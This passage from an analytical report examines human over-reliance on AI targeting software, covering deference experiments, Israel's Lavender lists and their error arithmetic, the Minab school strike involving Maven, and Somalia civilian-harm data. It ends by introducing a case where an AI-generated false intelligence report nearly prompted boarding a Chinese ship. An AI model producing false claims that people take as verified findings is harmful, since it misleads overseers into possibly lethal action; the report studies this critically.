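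Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision. In one series of clips, the cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not reliably prevent the mistake. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The sample was small, and the margins of error are wide enough that the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

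Paul Lushenko's 2025 study, *AI, Trust, and the War Room*, examined trust in AI among US military personnel through a conjoint experiment. Participants in such experiments judge hypothetical cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, this study and an earlier one found that participants trusted AI in theory and had a "conservative understanding" of how armed forces should use and oversee it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, several participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly.

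These answers are useful evidence about attitudes, but they cannot establish what people would do in an operation. The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning wrote afterwards that such a warning was not enough reason to shut one down. Someone who approves a machine's recommendation without much thought is unlikely to say so.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. The experiments on behaviour counted quite different things:

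| Study | Decision | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Any change of answer after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Switching to wrong advice, and not switching to right advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Enemy or civilian, then fire or withdraw | Reversals after the robot disagreed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve a strike or not | Approval with information from AI or from humans |
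| Dobos and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire | Right decisions with right, wrong or no labels |

The aircraft and robot experiments are easier to compare by how often people gave way when an adviser contradicted them. In the aircraft task, random advice would have contradicted about half of all first answers. The civilians changed their answers in 23 per cent of trials with advice from either a human or an AI, so they gave way to at most about 46 per cent of contradictions. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers, so they gave way to at most about 28 per cent. In the robot experiments, Holbrook's participants gave way 58 per cent of the time. These rates differ, but by much less than the headline figures of 3.9 and 58.3 per cent.

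The chance to check probably explains some of the remaining difference. Dobos's cadets could see the stranger in front of them, and the labels hardly mattered. The West Point cadets could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide in half of the rounds, and they deferred fairly rarely. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on, and they deferred most often. An officer who reads that software has linked a man to an armed group through his phone records may be closer to Holbrook's participants, because a picture of the man will not show whether the link is real.

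*Black Box Warfare* fits this pattern less well, perhaps partly because its participants could reject a strike. Rejecting a strike is the cautious choice for someone who is unsure, whereas the aircraft task has no cautious answer. Holbrook's participants were similarly cautious, and were less likely to change their first answer if it was "ally" than if it was "enemy". But a general reluctance to kill would lower approval of human and machine recommendations alike, so the preference for human analysts suggests some distrust of the machine as well.

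None of these experiments gave over-reliance much chance to develop. Psychologists have identified its main cause as a long run of correct outputs, after which people stop checking. The aircraft task had ten main rounds, and the cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The task's advice was also right only half the time, no better than guessing between two answers. In Shereshevsky's illustration, targeting software produces fifty targets a day. Someone who reviewed that many mostly sound recommendations every day for a month would learn from experience that the software is usually right, which no participant in these studies had the opportunity to do.

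The aircraft and robot experiments also required people to give their own answer before they saw any advice. Targeting software usually presents a candidate target first, so the officer may never form a separate opinion. Real reviewers could therefore defer to the machine more than these participants did.

Omission errors also went unmeasured. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only whether participants followed wrong advice, because participants had no chance to correct an error that the adviser had failed to mention. An officer may be suspicious of every strike the software recommends and still never think to look for people it failed to detect.

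The participants often differed from the people whose behaviour is in dispute. Cadets may reason differently from a serving analyst who has used one system for years. Even the Israeli personnel were in a study, where nobody would die and approving more strikes brought no reward. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether they had behaved differently because they knew it was a study. Testimony about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants, describes much more perfunctory approval than their answers suggest.

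Pressure from superiors could produce that kind of approval without any bias in the individual. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote them. The researchers suggest studying the problem with teams in a laboratory. An analyst in a targeting cell who rejects doubtful recommendations may have to explain to a superior why the list is getting shorter, which a cadet alone at a screen does not have to do.

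## Reviewing target lists made by a machine

The experiments did not include the long run of mostly correct recommendations that makes people stop checking. Officers who used Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, say they had such a run. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, gives the fullest account, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputes much of it, including the claim that Lavender produces a target list.

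### From features to names

Lavender takes features from surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Features are facts that might indicate a person belongs to an armed group. A person could score higher for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for appearing in Hamas files, or for often changing phone numbers and addresses, according to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, although civilians in a war also change phones and addresses.

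Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how Lavender works from a 2023 lecture by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. It believes the officer was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technique, positive-unlabelled learning. With this technique, engineers give the algorithm data on people they consider militants and on a larger group whose status they do not know. The algorithm looks for features that set the first group apart, then scores everyone by how closely they resemble that group. Lavender's scores run from 1 to 100.

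A high score therefore means that someone resembles the people used as examples of militants in the training data, and a militant's brother may resemble them too. The scores depend heavily on whom the engineers choose as examples. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the examples included civil defence workers. The source thought this made the system more likely to select other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

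Officers then choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate target. The software cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how many civilians its users will accept on the list for each extra fighter. Finally, an analyst is supposed to check each candidate against other intelligence.

A companion system, the Gospel, suggests buildings, tunnels and other objects to an analyst as targets, using sources such as satellite images and intercepted messages. According to the Post, a former Israeli chief of staff said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day. Human Rights Watch found less information about how the Gospel works than about Lavender, but thinks it probably learns the same way.

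### How a 1 per cent error rate makes a list 26 per cent wrong

Fighters are a small minority of almost any population, so finding them by score is harder than it sounds. Suppose that 3 per cent of a million people are fighters, and that a system finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else.

- Fighters on the list: 30,000 × 0.90 = 27,000
- Civilians on the list: 970,000 × 0.01 = 9,700
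- Share of the list that is wrong: 9,700 ÷ 36,700 = about 26 per cent

The system classifies almost 99 per cent of the million people correctly, yet about one in four people on its list is a civilian. Civilians outnumber fighters by 32 to one, so even a low error rate among them puts thousands on the list. To reduce the share of civilians on the list to 10 per cent, the system would have to mark about three civilians in every thousand instead of ten. If only 1 per cent of the population were fighters, more than half the people on the same system's list would be civilians.

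A claim that target-selection software is "90 per cent accurate" means little unless one knows what the figure measures. For Lavender, according to Abraham's sources, it was the share of people selected by the system who were found to be affiliated with Hamas, based on a random sample of several hundred that intelligence staff checked by hand. The sources said that this result persuaded the army, about two weeks into the war, to let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

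The sample was large enough, because the margin of error with 400 people would be about three percentage points. A bigger weakness is that "affiliated with Hamas" can include people who do not fight, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. The sample also described the list at only one threshold.

### What a lower threshold adds

Suppose the officers in the illustration can choose between three thresholds. The middle one gives the list above. At the high threshold, the machine finds 60 per cent of the fighters and marks 0.2 per cent of the civilians. At the low one, it finds 97 per cent and marks 4 per cent.

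| Threshold | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of list wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 1,940 | 10% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 29,100 | 38,800 | 57% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the names added include a larger share of civilians than the list as a whole. Lowering it from the middle setting to the low one adds 31,200 people, 93 per cent of them civilians, because the system had already found most of the fighters. Officers who had checked a sample at the high threshold would remember the system being right nine times in ten, and the new names would appear in the same format as the old ones.

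Lavender's error rate may have risen after the army checked a sample of its list. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without any, "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that the number of people marked changed all the time and peaked at 37,000. At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then marked police officers and civil defence staff. If the army took its sample before these changes, more than 10 per cent of the list may later have been wrong. Abraham does not report a second sample.

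At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 marked by mistake. The 37,000 were potential targets, and Abraham does not say how many of them Israel attacked, so 3,700 should not be read as the number of people attacked by mistake.

### The disputed review

B. said that officers checked the system's choices at first, but once they found it was usually right, they checked only that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, often listening to a voice, and described the human contribution as "zero added value" apart from a stamp of approval.

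This check could not catch what B. considered the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. It also could not catch cases where a man shared a militant's name and nickname. Another source said that Lavender marked some minors because targets did not have to be over 17.

The Israeli military (IDF) told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) adds that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence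 officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

These statements mostly describe the rules, which units may not have followed. But that would not fully explain the conflict, because Abraham's sources said the army itself had waived the independent check. The denial that any system predicts membership is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer described using machine learning to find "new terrorists".

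The Post's account lies between the two. Its sources said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources, but at the outset this fell to one. One soldier said poorly trained soldiers had sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

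Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in a footnote and conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. This argument has good support, since someone with authority must have cut the requirement from two sources to one. Their conclusion about the early reports, however, goes further than the Post's article does. The article gives review times of three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds, but it also reports the male-only check, the central detail of Abraham's story.

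The two explanations are compatible. Abraham's sources said they were essentially told to treat Lavender's output as an order, so they were criticizing commanders as much as hasty operators. If they were told this, the approvals are weak evidence of what individual officers believed, because an officer with doubts would have followed the same procedure. This could also explain why Israeli personnel distrusted targeting software in the replica experiment, where nobody had told them to accept its recommendations.

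Over-trust may instead have affected the people who set the procedure. Abandoning checks because a system is usually right is complacency, whether one analyst does it or a whole army. Another of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying that a junior militant did not justify the time and manpower that a senior commander did. That reasoning makes sense only if one puts a low value on the lives of a man marked by mistake and the people in his house.

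If Abraham's sources are right about the limits on civilian deaths, even a list with no mistaken targets would have left most of the permitted harm in place. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the IDF says it assesses every strike individually. With a limit of 15 and a list that is 10 per cent wrong, a hundred strikes would target ten men by mistake. Perfect review would save those ten and anyone near them, but the other ninety strikes could still kill up to 1,350 civilians within the rules. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) treat such totals as a minimum, although Abraham's sources described an upper limit.

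None of this testimony is easy to verify. Abraham has since co-directed *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel speak anonymously. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that much of its reporting had already appeared in print. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film does not independently verify the speakers' accounts, and that they discuss different subjects, so they are not 24 witnesses to Lavender. The Post's interviews are better corroboration because other reporters conducted them, though some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

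### How long a real review would take

The length of the list makes short reviews tempting. For example, ten analysts working eight-hour shifts every day could review 37,000 people once in under three days if they spent 20 seconds on each person. At one hour per person, the review would take them about 15 months.

According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock early in the war. If each had spent eight hours a day only on reviewing the list, they could have given every person on it an hour in just over two weeks. They also had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, so it would have taken longer. Still, it seems the army could have reviewed the list carefully if it had attacked more slowly or marked fewer people.

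B. reported doing "dozens" of these checks a day, and even 60 would take only 20 minutes in total. B. may have spent the rest of the day on later steps, such as estimating harm to civilians, but the checks could have taken several times longer without filling a shift.

### When better software lets through as many errors

The number of mistaken targets that survive review depends on three things:

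*errors that pass* = *list size* × *error rate* × *share of errors that reviewers miss*

Suppose a list has 1,000 targets and 10 per cent are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 20 through. Engineers then improve the software until only 2 per cent of its targets are wrong, but the reviewers become less vigilant and catch only 5 per cent of the errors. They now let 19 through, almost as many as before, even though the software makes one-fifth as many errors.

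No published study has measured whether real reviewers in a targeting cell would relax this much. The better software is still an improvement in one respect, because at most 20 errors would get through even if nobody checked anything, compared with 100 for the old software. But an army that counts on both the better software and the old catch rate would expect only four errors to pass, and would underestimate the number by a factor of almost five.

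The formula also uses a single catch rate for reviewers, but that rate depends on the kind of error. A check of each target's sex might catch every woman on the list but none of the men who had borrowed a militant's phone. If nearly all the errors are men, as B. suggested, reviewers will miss close to 100 per cent of the errors, however conscientiously they do this check.

### What a reviewer would need to see

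A reviewer can improve a target list only with information that separates fighters from civilians who resemble them. Rechecking the features behind a score usually does not help. If the software marked a man because he shares a chat group with a militant, an analyst who confirms that he is in the group learns nothing new about whether he fights.

Independent evidence can make a target list much more accurate. The list discussed earlier contained 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. If a human source would confirm 80 per cent of the fighters as militants but only 10 per cent of the civilians, requiring one such confirmation would leave 21,600 fighters and 970 civilians, and the share of the list that is wrong would fall from 26 to about 4 per cent. A second, equally good source would bring it below 1 per cent. These rates are invented, and two informants who repeat the same rumour count as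 one, but they show how much more of a list might be wrong if an army reduced the requirement from two sources to one, and then to none. The requirement would also remove real fighters from the list, 5,400 with the first confirmation and 4,320 more with the second.

To catch the errors that Abraham's sources described, an analyst would need to know who has the phone now, when someone last confirmed this, and whether another person has the same name. They would also need to see evidence against the match, such as a job in the civil defence service, and how far the score is above the threshold. Human Rights Watch argues that users should be able to check how a tool reached its output and which data it used. The Post reports that individual analysts could open the information behind a prediction, so at least some of this was available to analysts who had the time and a reason to look.

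Reviewers need similar detail about estimates of civilian harm. A soldier told the Post that the unit used software to estimate how many people remained in an area during a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and compared the count with the number of residents. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The estimate left out people whose phones were off or out of power, and children who had no phone. Someone who saw only the green light would have no reason to ask about them.

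Reviewers also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, lists concerns about Israel's targeting software, including a lack of post-strike assessments that could improve how the military uses it. Without these assessments, an analyst who mistakenly approves a man as a target may never learn that someone else was carrying his phone, and so may count the case as one the machine got right.

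## Speed and volume: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. This mistake was much easier to spot than one made with Lavender, because a satellite image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Officers who used Lavender had to judge whether a man was a fighter, which a picture of him would rarely settle.

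The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of the known details come from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose articles the Los Angeles Times carried. The death toll is uncertain. An earlier Bloomberg article, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, gave an estimate of nearly 200 deaths, including 120 children. In March the Iranian authorities claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, but a journalist told Fox News that nobody had independently confirmed those figures (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

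### What Maven combines and recommends

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, prepared the attack with the Maven Smart System. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that people use "Maven" to mean both a set of computer-vision models that recognise objects in images and the Smart System itself, a Palantir platform that puts the models' output on a single map with other intelligence. The platform can take in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and in 2024 Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources.

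When a model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. When the user selects the box, the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same platform. Maven can also suggest targets, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise relevant documents for it, according to Albergotti's (2026) report for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, as *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes, but a school can appear in blue only if the underlying data identify it as one.

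The software has made targeting much faster. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, said that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). She said this was eroding the ability to verify or cross-check.

The best-known measure of the gain compares twenty people with the 2,000 of 2003. It comes from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSIS dates the result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates it to 2022. Either way, the study compared twenty people in an exercise with a cell that had fought a real war. It measured how efficiently the artillery fired, which does not show how often a team would pick the wrong target.

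It is also unclear how much checking disappeared along with the staff. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that rough figure held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full-time. Twenty people who did no collecting would do a third as much. That might be enough if the software's analysis were good, but they would then depend on the software.

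Some users seem to approve its output very quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be rubber-stamping or a trained analyst confirming obvious tanks in clear pictures.

### From naval facility to school

Walls and new entrances had separated the school from the base by about 2017, according to an analysis of commercial satellite images in the Los Angeles Times. An image from 2018 showed markings on the ground where children played and lined up for assembly. The school also operated openly, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

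In 2019, at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site while examining possible future targets in Iran, and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times reports that the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and that the remark never reached a commander. Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst recognised the building as a school and told one other person.

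The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office wrote that the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some of the targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years out of date. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

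MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists. A planner who checked the school against the no-strike list would therefore probably have consulted the same database whose error had made it a target, and found nothing to contradict the entry.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. The naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Centcom's list because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list had taken staff hours in past conflicts.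 The Los Angeles Times cites people involved in the review who say Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

The site then went through the stages of approval, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, weapons planners, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. This many reviews should catch an error, but only if some of the reviewers look at different evidence. If five reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of catching a wrong database entry, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If they all take the entry as given, they will miss it every time. A lawyer can correctly advise that a naval facility is a lawful target, and a planner can choose a suitable missile for it, without either checking whether the site is still a naval facility.

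The military has an optional procedure for asking that question, called "target vetting", in which officials assess the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and the Los Angeles Times reported that Centcom did vet targets before the war. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If officials vetted the school using images that old, they may have approved the old entry again.

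A second group might have checked who was in the building. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. These teams mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staff fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 across the teams affected, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

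### What over-reliance explains

People began to blame AI within days of the strike. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to "human error in wartime". Yet the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which quotes that report, describes a preliminary Centcom assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

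Albergotti made the fullest case against blaming AI. The Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts choose in advance, and it had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Former officials said people had missed both public information about the school and changes in the satellite pictures. They thought AI might have caught the mistake, since it can take in far more information than people can. They also thought even an ordinary internet search could have prevented the strike.

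Officials directly involved in the investigation later gave Bloomberg an account in which the software played a larger role. They said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data behind Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

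These accounts can be reconciled. People created the outdated entry and left it in place, and software helped turn it into a target for the first day. If the officials Bloomberg cited are right, some staff did not look for the error themselves because they relied too heavily on the software. This would be an unusual error of omission because, by Palantir's account, the staff at Centcom were counting on a check that Maven was never supposed to make. The students in Skitka's flight simulator relied on an aid that usually announced the events they had to notice.

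The misunderstanding matters because it changes what the absence of a warning means. Suppose that 10 entries in a list of 1,000 are out of date. If software flags nine of them and nothing else, one of the 991 unflagged entries is out of date, or about 0.1 per cent. If the software does not check for out-of-date entries, it flags none of them, and 1 per cent of the unflagged entries are out of date. A planner who wrongly believes the software makes this check would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, however accurate the software is at the tasks it does perform.

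Albergotti's sources describe a practice that could have made this worse. Reviewers who noticed something odd about a target would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare older and newer images of it, so the comparison began only after a person became suspicious. If Centcom's staff were waiting for software to flag a problem, the comparison would not have started.

Even an officer who distrusted Maven might have had no time to look up the school, because work that used to take hours had to be done in minutes. But haste does not explain why the entry was still wrong in 2026. Analysts who reviewed the building in earlier years also left the entry unchanged, and they were not preparing 1,000 strikes for the next day. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence.

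The staff cuts removed people whose job was to bring such evidence. If one person spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Ten people could finish in two long days. But officials also told Bloomberg of a decision not to involve the team in planning, so the nine people who were cut might not have helped even if they had kept their jobs. The Los Angeles Times adds that it is unclear whether the team's usual checks would have raised doubts about the school. Mapping the civilian surroundings of a building with a playground does, however, seem a promising way to identify a school.

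Maven may also have contributed to the haste, even if everyone who used it trusted it exactly as much as it deserved. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven, so an assault of this size might have been impractical without the software. A slower campaign might still have hit the school, because a list of 100 targets could have included a supposed naval facility that planners considered a priority.

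On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The reporting on Minab does not contradict this. People approved the strike, but the information they relied on was years out of date.

### Findings and changes since the strike

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation, which reached Centcom for review in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. On 14 July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

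A UN fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike the same day on Lamerd that killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The mission wrote that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, as the laws of war require, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

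The mission's finding does not depend on whether AI caused the error. If Centcom could feasibly have checked a recent image, its staff's belief that Maven would do so explains the omission but probably does little to excuse it.

Palantir has changed Maven since the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This supports the view of Albergotti's sources that software could have found the error, and suggests that Maven did not have these functions in February. It does not show how well they work, and staff could come to rely on them too much as well.

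The strike did not slow Maven's adoption. On 9 March, nine days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon officials that the system would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, tried to answer that question with older data from Somalia in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). According to Manson, American special forces there received Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the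 figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

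The larger problem is that American policy changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed Obama-era rules requiring near certainty before a strike. More junior commanders could also approve strikes. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, found that American activity in Somalia had escalated dramatically since July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. The "before" period thus mixes more than a year under the strict rules with about nine months under the loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December would isolate Maven's effect somewhat better, but would leave few strikes to compare.

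Maven's arrival also did not mean that anyone was using it. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the deaths, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

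A strike in April 2018 illustrates the difficulty. It killed a 22-year-old woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her four-year-old daughter, who were travelling in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that members of an American task force watching live video of the truck mistook the woman and child for a man. The strike came after Maven's arrival, but people misreading a video under looser rules would be enough to explain it.

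Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same gaps in the data would hide any benefit. Without Maven, more or fewer civilians might have been killed under the looser rules, and the Airwars figures don't show which.

In one other case the link to Maven is much more direct. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to conclude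 that the people in it were a threat.

### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters of AI targeting argue that people make such mistakes all the time and that better software would prevent some of them. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians who died in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone video sooner. An adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also sees potential for AI to help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. During an early raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, and such software could plausibly also find a child near a target. But the Kabul claim can't be tested, and one detection doesn't show how many lives the software would save.

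Critics of Maven often cite a test in which it correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figures come from a Bloomberg report on the 18th Airborne Corps, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* excerpted in February 2024. The test was at least two years old by the aftermath of the Iran war, and CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Manson's book gives lower figures, below 30 per cent and at times below 10, but they describe the first generation of models in unfamiliar terrain. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where a building undoubtedly stood at the coordinates and the error was about who used it.

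To reduce total civilian deaths, greater precision would also have to outpace the growth in the number of strikes. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would still rise by half. Centcom had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. If only one target in a thousand was based on an entry as outdated as the one for Minab, that would be 13 in under six weeks.

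## How a machine's conclusion comes to look like a human one

The officers who approved the Minab strike relied on a database entry that people had failed to correct. Later in the same war, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's claim, which the officers who planned the boarding seem to have taken for an analyst's own finding. Software can also mislead a reviewer by leaving some options off the screen. Even a careful reviewer is vulnerable to both problems, because they arise before the review begins.

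### The report on the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen of CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). In the spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military then made plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

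Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays the steps that led there:

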